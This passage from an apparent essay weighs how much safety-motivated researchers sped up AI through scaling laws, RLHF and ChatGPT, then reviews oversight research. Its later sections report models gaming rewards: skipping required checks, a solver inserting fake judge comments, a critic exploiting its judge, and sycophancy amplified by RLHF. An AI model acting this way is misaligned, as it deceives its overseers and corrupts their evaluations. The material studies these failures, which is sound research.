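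Heaven's article describes RLHF as ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but the researchers he interviewed put more emphasis on other things. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, said the team had added conversational data and adjusted the training a little, and that the data had a big positive effect. Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not very different from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and better at working out what people wanted. Leike, who led the alignment team, noted that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, though he credited the work of making ChatGPT more aligned with what people wanted to do with it. As for why it had spread so fast, he admitted, "we don't understand", a remark Futurism quoted in its headline, *Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know*.

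Schulman gave Patel a more technical reason for the importance of dialogue. The instruction-following models had a vague task, something like completing a text helpfully, which confused both the models and the people labelling their data. Everyone has some idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Trainers who shared that idea gave more consistent feedback, so the model acquired a more coherent personality and a better sense of its limits. Early versions claimed to have sent emails or ordered a taxi. The team fixed this with about 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things. So few examples fixed a fault that would have made the product look ridiculous, which suggests that some of the improvement people attribute to the algorithm may have come from well-chosen data.

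Patel also asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come decently close, but not by training it once on answers written by people, because models are bad at imitating text they would never have produced themselves. The outsider would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's outputs and training it on the corrected versions. Schulman said this would look "a bit more like RL" and would have taken real effort. He also thought the instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT would have come decently close with a chat interface, although it was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

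Schulman's answer is probably the best single piece of evidence in the dispute. He led the project and had helped invent the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, so he had no obvious reason to play down the algorithm's importance. His answer supports Christiano on reinforcement learning, but only if the alternative is a laborious process that still depends on human feedback. It gives less support to the idea that OpenAI could simply have collected some good dialogues. It is also one expert's judgment about an untested alternative.

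The public response to ChatGPT was far larger than OpenAI expected. The team had considered chatbots a backwater with no successful precedents, according to TechYes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientists, after it generated false research. Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had taken up to two years to reach a million subscribed users.

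OpenAI's staff had been using models trained with RLHF for a long time and still did not foresee ChatGPT's success. If RLHF had made the model obviously much better, they should have been among the first to know. Their surprise fits Christiano's explanation that the public had not seen what language models could do until ChatGPT suddenly showed them. The comparison of user numbers can't separate the causes, because OpenAI changed the price, interface, base model and fine-tuning between the two products. A free chat interface to text-davinci-002 would have been a much better test, but OpenAI never released one.

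RLHF may also have affected the decision to release ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many requests automatically from its training on human preferences. The team compared it with models already on the market, found it somewhat more factual and safer in limited tests, and decided to release it. Galactica had been public for only three days before it was withdrawn. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT too if it had embarrassed the company as badly, even if it answered sensible questions well. OpenAI used RLHF to teach the model to refuse, though supervised training can also do this.

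Reinforcement learning probably made ChatGPT noticeably better without being the main reason for its popularity. A version trained by repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning, with the same base model and free interface, would probably still have astonished people. It is much harder to imagine ChatGPT without any human feedback. That weakens the defence somewhat, because the alternative to RLHF that Christiano had in mind also drew on his old team's work. The alignment team had hired and trained the contractors, collected the customers' prompts and built the supervised models. Critics have a stronger case against that whole effort to make GPT-3 follow instructions than against the reinforcement learning algorithm used in its final step.

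### What became of RLHF

Developers have since replaced or supplemented each part of the procedure used for ChatGPT. Human judges were the most expensive part. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model decide which of two replies better followed a list of written principles, and trained a reward model on those decisions. Anthropic used AI feedback only for harmlessness and still relied on human judgments for helpfulness.

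Other developers dropped reinforcement learning. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes several rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Meta had also tried the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and found that direct preference optimisation needed less compute for large models and performed better. This gives some support to Christiano's view that the particular algorithm mattered less than it seemed to in early 2023, although direct preference optimisation still learns from human preferences.

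The largest change has been reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In its report on R1 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described rewarding a pretrained model for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, which raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. RLHF had never produced a gain like that on a test of reasoning. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, but a program that compares a number with the correct one is much harder to exploit.

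DeepSeek still used preferences in the last stage of R1's training, when it added a reward model for helpfulness. It used this reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that the model began to exploit it if training went on longer. The preferences came from another DeepSeek model, which compared pairs of replies, so even this part relied on AI feedback. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes a similar mixture, with rules to score tasks that have definite answers and a reward model trained on human preferences to score those that don't.

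Feedback from people can still change a widely used product, sometimes for the worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It concluded that the new reward had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

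## Would others have done it, and how much later?

To estimate how much safety-motivated researchers sped up AI through scaling laws and RLHF, we have to estimate how long everyone else would have taken to develop them. Similarly, if a chemist discovers a drug in 2020 that a rival would have found in 2023, patients get the drug three years early, but after that things are much the same as if the rival had discovered it.

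People on both sides have sometimes treated "it would have happened anyway" as settling the question. One critic argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF without him, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, he was to blame for its effect on capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. He had always expected someone to develop RLHF, but "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and he thought this was the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. He pointed out that the same excuse would cover scaling up language models, which people would also have done for other reasons.

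An early invention does not bring forward everything that depends on it by the same amount. OpenAI published RLHF for language models in September 2019 and released InstructGPT in January 2022. A rival that published the same method in the middle of 2021 would have been nearly two years behind on the method, but perhaps only months behind on the product. Powerful AI also needs chips, data centres and trained engineers, so developing one method a year earlier usually brings powerful AI forward by less than a year.

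The answer also depends on which researchers one imagines removing. Without Christiano, OpenAI would still have had Amodei and Irving. If there had been no safety-motivated researchers at all, OpenAI would have had neither, Anthropic would not exist, and DeepMind would have lacked many of the people who worked on human feedback. Most of the defences address only one person or one product, although the charge is about the whole group.

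### Scaling laws before OpenAI

More than two years before OpenAI's scaling paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data. They found this in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition by training models on larger and larger subsets of each dataset, using about 50 years of GPU time. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so ten times the data cut the error by 15% to 55%, depending on the task. OpenAI's later exponent for text, 0.095, falls inside this range. Better architectures lowered the error at every dataset size but did not make the curve steeper.

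The Baidu researchers also wanted to use such forecasts to estimate how much data and compute it would take to beat the best existing results. They complained that progress in architecture depended on "unreliable epiphany", and described bigger datasets and more computing as a lower-risk way to improve a product. Their argument is close to the later one that scaling laws "de-risk" investment, and Baidu had ordinary commercial reasons for making it.

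Amodei, later a safety researcher, complicates this example because he had been involved in scaling at Baidu before it published its main result. Hestness and colleagues cited Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser he had helped build, as earlier evidence. Its error had followed a power law as the team added data to a model with a fixed 68 million parameters. They also traced the idea back to a 2001 study of a language task that used up to a billion words. But Amodei had joined OpenAI by July 2016, and he is not among the nine authors of the 2017 paper. Baidu would very probably have found its power laws without him.

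The closest forerunner, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* by Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, came out in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. It combined model size and data in one formula. Apart from an adjustment for models so weak that they do no better than guessing, the formula has the same three terms as the one Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022. The team, based mainly at MIT, fitted the formula to small models and predicted the error of larger ones. On one image dataset and one text dataset, they fitted it to models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and the average error of the forecasts was under 5%.

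Rosenfeld and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale than OpenAI. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in OpenAI's study, and their largest text dataset had 100 million words. The Baidu team related error and model size to data, but neither group fitted a law for compute. OpenAI added that law, a much wider range of sizes and a rule for dividing a compute budget, all for the kind of model that GPT-3 would be.

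These were valuable additions, but other people had most of what they needed to make them. Many of the training runs were cheap, the formula was public, and interest in large Transformers was growing. Someone else would probably have published a usable compute law a year or two later, and a five-year delay seems unlikely.

The safety team's decision to act on the scaling law may have been harder to replace than its discovery of the law. The Baidu paper was public for more than two years, and in that time nobody, including Baidu, used it to justify a model the size of GPT-3. This was probably partly because the field overlooked a good idea and partly because there was not yet an obvious model to scale. The Baidu team's translation experiments used LSTMs, and GPT-1 did not appear until mid-2018. Whichever reason mattered more, the safety team deserves more of the credit or blame for being willing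 to commit a supercomputer on the basis of the trend than for finding it.

### Who else would have paid for GPT-3?

Hao concluded from her reporting that no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, put unqualified sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. She attributed OpenAI's willingness to its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however good, would have received $1 billion for an expensive technology without explaining exactly what it would look like and what it would be for.

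But the largest language models were already growing quickly:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

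Between BERT and Turing-NLG, the largest model grew 50-fold in 16 months. At that pace, a model with 175 billion parameters would have arrived around the end of November 2020, about six months after GPT-3. The delay without the safety team would probably have been longer. Nvidia's model was an enlarged GPT-2, so the trend already reflected some of the team's influence. Each further increase in size also cost more and needed someone's approval.

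Google and DeepMind approved steps of this size before ChatGPT. A month after the GPT-3 paper, Google published GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters. GShard used only a small part of the network for each token, so it took far less compute to train than GPT-3, but Google must have started on it before the GPT-3 paper came out. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. Gopher's size and the length of its training text imply that it took about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

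Remmelt Ellen, who has supported the training programme AI Safety Camp, went further than Hao in a September 2025 critique of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that no other company was prepared to train Transformers on text at this scale, that Google had avoided copyrighted text, and that training on a library-sized collection was unheard of. T5 is a counterexample to much of this. Google trained it in 2019 on about 750 gigabytes of web pages, many of them under copyright, and the model processed about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM show that other laboratories would also pay for the compute. Hao's narrower claim still holds, because neither company reorganised itself around language models until ChatGPT came out.

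It is harder to tell whether they would have built these models without GPT-3 as an example. Gopher is weak evidence that they would, because GPT-3 had helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and Irving, the Gopher paper's last-named author, had brought OpenAI's arguments for scaling with him. PaLM is somewhat better evidence, because Google had invented the Transformer, owned the chips, and employed people who had studied scaling elsewhere. Two of the nine Baidu authors, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, had worked on T5 by the end of 2019, and Narang is the second-named author of the PaLM paper. But PaLM came 23 months after GPT-3 had shown that a giant model could learn from examples in its prompt.

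The most likely replacements for Amodei's team may have been other people at OpenAI. Radford, Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had their own reasons to want a big model, and Microsoft would have built its supercomputer anyway. Without the safety team, OpenAI might have followed the colleagues who preferred smaller steps, trained a model with perhaps 20 or 50 billion parameters in 2020, and built larger ones once that worked. This evidence best fits a delay of six months to two years for a model like GPT-3. The delay could have been longer if the pessimists about scaling had won the argument at the companies that could afford to test it.

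### RLHF outside the safety team

Christiano thinks someone else would have done RLHF once it started to matter commercially. His main candidate is Schulman, who he says would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka found this example unconvincing because he thought Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that this argument would have stopped Schulman, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

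As a better test, Habryka proposed looking for RLHF teams at organisations that did not descend from Christiano's work. He believed that no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which had many of the same people, had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT.

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla. People compared Sparrow's replies and tried to make it break any of 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. DeepMind trained one reward model on the comparisons and another to detect broken rules, then used both in reinforcement learning. So Habryka was wrong about the state of the field, but Sparrow does not pass his test, because the paper's last-named author, Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, and DeepMind had been a partner in the original 2017 experiments.

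Google's LaMDA is a more independent case. Google announced this chatbot, which grew out of its earlier Meena project, in 2021. Google paid people to rate replies for safety and for qualities such as making sense and being interesting, and the model learned to predict these ratings. For each user message, LaMDA generated several replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety rating, and picked the best of the rest. Google had built something very like a reward model, but used it to choose among finished replies rather than to train LaMDA by reinforcement learning.

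University researchers were using other parts of the method. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first results with language models, Florian Böhm and colleagues in Germany and Israel used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to maximise a score learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. Two years earlier, Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used a KL penalty to keep a melody-writing network close to its original training.

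So many of the parts were available that a company trying to build a chatbot in 2022 is unlikely to have gone years without combining them. Christiano, who had talked to many people at OpenAI before he began, thought it was never plausible that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models. He thought that if the world had gone without RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

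The alternative might not have been ready by ChatGPT's launch date, though. OpenAI's alignment team had already learned how to hire and instruct contractors and how to notice when a model was exploiting its reward, and a newcomer would have had to repeat some of the mistakes that team had learned from. A well-behaved chatbot seems more likely to have arrived a few months to a year later than on the same date. Character.AI is an example of what was coming anyway. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led Google's chatbot project, left Google in 2021 to start the company, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022.

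### How quickly do researchers notice a good idea?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the usual assumption in arguments about replaceability that somebody will soon pick up any valuable idea. It compares research to financial markets, which become efficient only when many well-informed people compete to exploit every opportunity. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning and they were under little commercial pressure, so valuable ideas could go unused. Conjecture warned researchers not to assume that something obvious to them was obvious to everyone.

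Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It says a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew about this technique a few years before the big laboratories took it up, and it thought the delay had drastically slowed progress. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued instead that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had hardly slowed progress.

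Habryka's recollection of earlier arguments about RLHF gives Conjecture some support. Though he said he might have misremembered, he recalled Christiano arguing that a lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial AI, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. If Habryka is right, Christiano made the inference that Conjecture warns against, and it predicted poorly. Few companies were working on RLHF in 2021, but within two years it was a standard part of making a chatbot.

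The safety researchers' work between 2017 and 2020 was harder to replace than similar work would be now, because competition among AI companies has grown. A technique that might have gone unnoticed for two years from 2018 would have had far more people looking for it in 2023.

Conjecture also thought the direction of the field was less inevitable than Christiano did. In its replies to commenters, it suggested that without GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have settled on a different approach, such as breaking problems into parts for smaller networks to solve. Christiano thinks fundamentals, such as how well a method works, matter more than chance in AI and other technologies. The record of 2018 to 2020 supports his view on large Transformers, because Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were all building them. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone else would have made one general-purpose model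 and offered it to the public through a text box.

### Does a small push grow into a large one?

Conjecture also claimed that a small early push to AI capabilities could make them reach a dangerous level much sooner. Its essay illustrates this with a graph of capabilities rising exponentially, beside a second curve that gets such a push. If this is right, even a brief acceleration in 2019 could turn into a long one, which would change every estimate of the speed-up.

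Commenters objected to the arithmetic. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10%. Every later level then arrives about 50 days sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late. The difference in capability between the curves keeps growing, but the time between them stays constant. One commenter concluded that the speed-up is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, with no extra time added for compounding. The "small" push in the graph was about a full doubling.

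Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion and investment grows by 20% a year, the extra is worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. It would grow to about $12.4 billion, but all the other investment would grow too. If the $2 billion was 1% of the total at the start, it would still be 1% after ten years, and investment would reach any given level about 20 days sooner.

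The result is different if growth is faster than exponential, as another commenter noted. This might happen if better AI speeds up AI research. In the simplest version, the rate of progress is proportional to the square of the level already reached, and capabilities grow towards infinity at a definite date. Raising them by 10% then removes about 9% of the time left before that date, which is 1.8 years if 20 years remain but less than six months if five remain. Earlier pushes save more time in this model, so Conjecture's conclusion could be right even though its graph does not support it.

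One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, however, guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI forward by only about half a year. Impressive models encourage people to build chip factories and train engineers, but both take time. The commenter added that the field would make up for a missing technique like RLHF especially quickly, because the idea is fairly obvious and needs no long preparation.

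Half a year per year is a convenient middle value rather than a measurement, and there is very little data to settle the question. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, described preliminary work on whether progress slows after a big advance, as it would if technologies tended to return to a fixed trend. Progress apparently did not slow, in AI or in other fields, which suggests that a head start can last. But the dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics.

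### Would the money have come anyway?

Some safety-motivated people contributed money instead of research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic. He told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023) that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". This plan assumes that another investor would otherwise have supplied the same sum. If so, Tallinn's money doesn't speed anything up, and the company gets an owner who worries about the risks. By the time of the interview, he thought the plan had failed, because people at the companies were privately concerned but publicly avoided doing anything about it.

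In 2025 Tallinn answered Ellen's criticism that he and other wealthy donors had helped Anthropic get started. He wrote that critics usually imply, wrongly, that AI would have developed much more slowly without his investments. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most of the alternative histories he could imagine, venture capitalists funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thought the founders could have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms. He was less sure whether having investors who cared about safety had helped them recruit. Ellen largely agreed about the money, saying Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

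Tallinn has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible for 2021, when GPT-3 already existed and its makers were the people asking for money. It would be much less convincing for earlier years, when investors had seen nothing comparable. Ellen thinks Open Philanthropy's $30 million kept OpenAI going after Musk, its largest backer, left. Even when OpenAI had GPT-2 to show, it had to win over a sceptical Bill Gates. The safety researchers showed investors what funding could produce, which made later funding easier to replace.

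Tallinn did accept one form of the criticism. An individual investor may be replaceable, but he thought it was fair to ask what would happen if everyone in his position followed the same policy. Conjecture made a similar argument about researchers. If each of them reasons that someone else would do the work, the small accelerations add up, and the "someone else" may be another safety researcher. For example, Irving's team at DeepMind could have replaced OpenAI's work on RLHF only because he had moved there.

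### From a few days to a few years

Guesses about the size of the speed-up range from days to years. Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each person was estimating:

| Who | Missing from the imagined history | What comes later | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1–4 weeks |
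| Habryka | ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8–16 weeks |
| Ellen | OpenAI as a whole | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

Christiano estimated that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, though he called this a wild guess. He put himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top 10. A 0.3% speedup over four years saves only 4.4 days, but 100 people with the same effect would account for 30% of all progress. If ten members of the safety team each sped up progress by between 0.3% and 1%, and their effects added up, the total over the same four years would be between six weeks and five months.

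Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT came out of an argument with Habryka, who thought it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable, partly because he thought the effects people claimed for all the important events in AI added up to far more than the actual change. Habryka then explained that he was counting total AI investment in 2023 as $200–500 billion, including spending inside the big technology companies. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

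They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra money would bring AGI. Christiano thought a 2–5% increase might bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he settled on one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so this assumption explains most of the gap between their estimates. Habryka also included the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

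The estimate of ChatGPT's effect also depends on the assumed total for AI spending. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion on AI in 2023. If that total were right, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase instead of 2–5%.

The release dates provide a rough check. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT the public would probably have noticed how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, and half of that delay would have carried through to powerful AI, then ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by seven or eight weeks. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks requires either that the public would have taken longer to notice or that the early start of the race did lasting damage.

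These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, not RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks on his numbers. Christiano thought RLHF had mattered much less, so his figure would be a small part of one to four weeks. The evidence from InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 puts the effect between these two estimates. Habryka's estimate also holds only if nobody else would have supplied a substitute in time, and a company with GPT-3.5 and a few more months could probably have made one.

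Ellen's guess is for a different scenario, in which all of OpenAI is missing, including Radford, Sutskever, Altman and the Microsoft partnership. It also estimates the delay to a chatbot instead of to powerful AI. Ellen believes Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles to that chatbot, but his number is for the absence of the whole company. It also assumes that Google had little interest in scaling, which PaLM makes doubtful. A three-year delay would have put the first ChatGPT-like product in late 2025. By then Google would have had LaMDA for over four years and PaLM for more than three, and Character.AI would have been public for three.

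One more calculation shows why people who share a concern about AI risk can reach such different totals. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* suggested multiplying the share of AI researchers who work on safety by how much each of them advances capabilities compared with someone who is trying to. The commenter put the first at 1–10% and the second at about 10%, so safety research would account for 0.1–1% of the progress that comes from AI research, or 1.5 to 15 days' worth over four years. But the commenter thought others in the safety community would put the second figure at 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work, which would make the result 10 to 100 times as large.

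Ten percent is reasonable for a typical safety researcher, who might study how to detect deception in a small model. It is much too low for the people in this dispute, Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish, who were building the most capable language model in the world and were better at it than most people whose only aim was to build one.

A better estimate for the group starts with GPT-3. If a similar model would have come six months to two years later without them, and half of that delay would have carried through to powerful AI, they brought it forward by three months to a year. The delays for scaling laws and RLHF mostly overlap with this one, so adding them would overstate the effect. The evidence about what Google and the rest of OpenAI would have done is thin, and nobody has tested the assumption that half the delay carries through. But the range is well above the few days Christiano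 claims for himself, and below the several years some critics have in mind.

Christiano also thinks the main argument that safety-motivated people did harm comes from their work training language models such as GPT-3, not from RLHF. He worked on both, so his estimate of a few days includes his own small share of that training, but not Amodei's much larger one.

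## What safety research gained

Defenders of this work have to show that safety research gained enough to justify powerful AI arriving perhaps three months to a year sooner. They claim that the work gave researchers a base for scalable oversight and the chance to study dangerous behaviour in capable models. They also claim that human feedback made models easier to steer than the alternatives would have.

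Christiano argues that most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that few people will work on a method's deeper flaws until somebody has built it. He also thinks that much of the earlier alignment research dealt with problems RLHF would solve anyway and missed the ways RLHF fails. Other defenders add that a new oversight method has to beat plain human feedback, so researchers needed a working version of plain human feedback for comparison.

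### Oversight built on human feedback

RLHF works only as well as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend that ability while keeping RLHF's basic structure, in which somebody's judgment becomes a reward.

The simplest method is AI-assisted evaluation, in which a model critiques an answer, for example by pointing out a bug in a program, and a person reads the critique before judging. Recursive reward modelling repeats this step. Developers use RLHF to train assistants on tasks people can judge, people use those assistants to judge harder tasks, and their judgments train the next assistants. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between two models in *AI safety via debate*. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

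Early tests of debate were disappointing, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not help judges. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise judges did not reliably do better with it than when answering alone.

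The best evidence for debate as a training method came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes accepted a solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25.

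Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win by writing comments that appeared to come from someone else, such as the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is typical of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak, which was slightly higher (74.7% against 72.6%). Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

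The critic needed a word limit, though. Without one, it won almost every exchange because its long responses persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict it. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded objections, and late in training it rarely confirmed them. Mathematics is convenient for studying debate because answers are right or wrong. It is still unknown whether debate works on questions without clear answers, where people need it most.

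The judges in that experiment were models, and people may behave differently. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half began with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the correct claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single model argued for one answer, which the team used as a stand-in for RLHF, accuracy did not improve. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

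Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The team rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that biases how readers see the rest. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The team kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But training a model to win debates would reward it for finding such arguments.

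A full debate may not be necessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code and logic problems, a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them.

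### Failures that researchers can now measure

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had to illustrate reward hacking with an imaginary robot that disabled its own vision. Researchers can now count how often real systems do something similar. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step computing tasks, such as processing data or searching logs. Each task could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The instructions did not mention monitoring, but software recorded every command. Thaman scored honesty separately from the correctness of the final answer.

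Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same design and pretraining but then learned mainly from example answers, had a rate of 0.6%. Reinforcement learning probably caused the difference, but the comparison does not prove it because the two models differed in all their later training. In 72% of reward hacking cases, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as ordinary problem-solving. Closing off the loopholes cut the rate by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. GPT-3 could not have attempted tasks like these, so this research had to wait for more capable models.

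*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also concludes that reward hacking comes from training capable models on imperfect measures of what people want, rather than from particular training choices.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has a more direct connection to RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that training on a reward increases any behaviour that is over-represented among the outputs with high rewards. A slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before RLHF, and labellers prefer agreement to correction 52.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a reward gap of 0.1. If the penalty strength β is also 0.1, the best possible model under the penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.7, and so agrees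 40% of the time. (For simplicity, this assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another.)

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions, especially when there were more answers, and less common on the rest. The team proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to keep sycophancy at its original level. They have not tried this in a full training run, and it would need a reliable way to detect agreement.

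The experiments show that safety researchers can now predict on which questions a system will exploit its reward, and test a remedy, whereas in 2016 they could say only that it might happen. Critics can fairly object that RLHF helped to create the problem being studied, though pretrained models are sycophantic too, and R1-Zero's record suggests that reinforcement learning without human feedback has its own failures.

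### Easier to steer than what?

How much RLHF helped developers steer models depends on what they would have used without it. Before RLHF, many people who thought about alignment wondered how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand. Developers might instead have relied on rewards a program can calculate, such as winning a game or proving a theorem, and hoped that good behaviour would follow as the systems became more intelligent.

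RLHF is clearly better than either. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) are mostly critical of it in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they credit it with letting people communicate a goal without specifying a reward function, and with reducing reward hacking compared to hand-written rewards. The highest rate in Thaman's test came from a model trained without human feedback, which is consistent with this, though one model is weak evidence.

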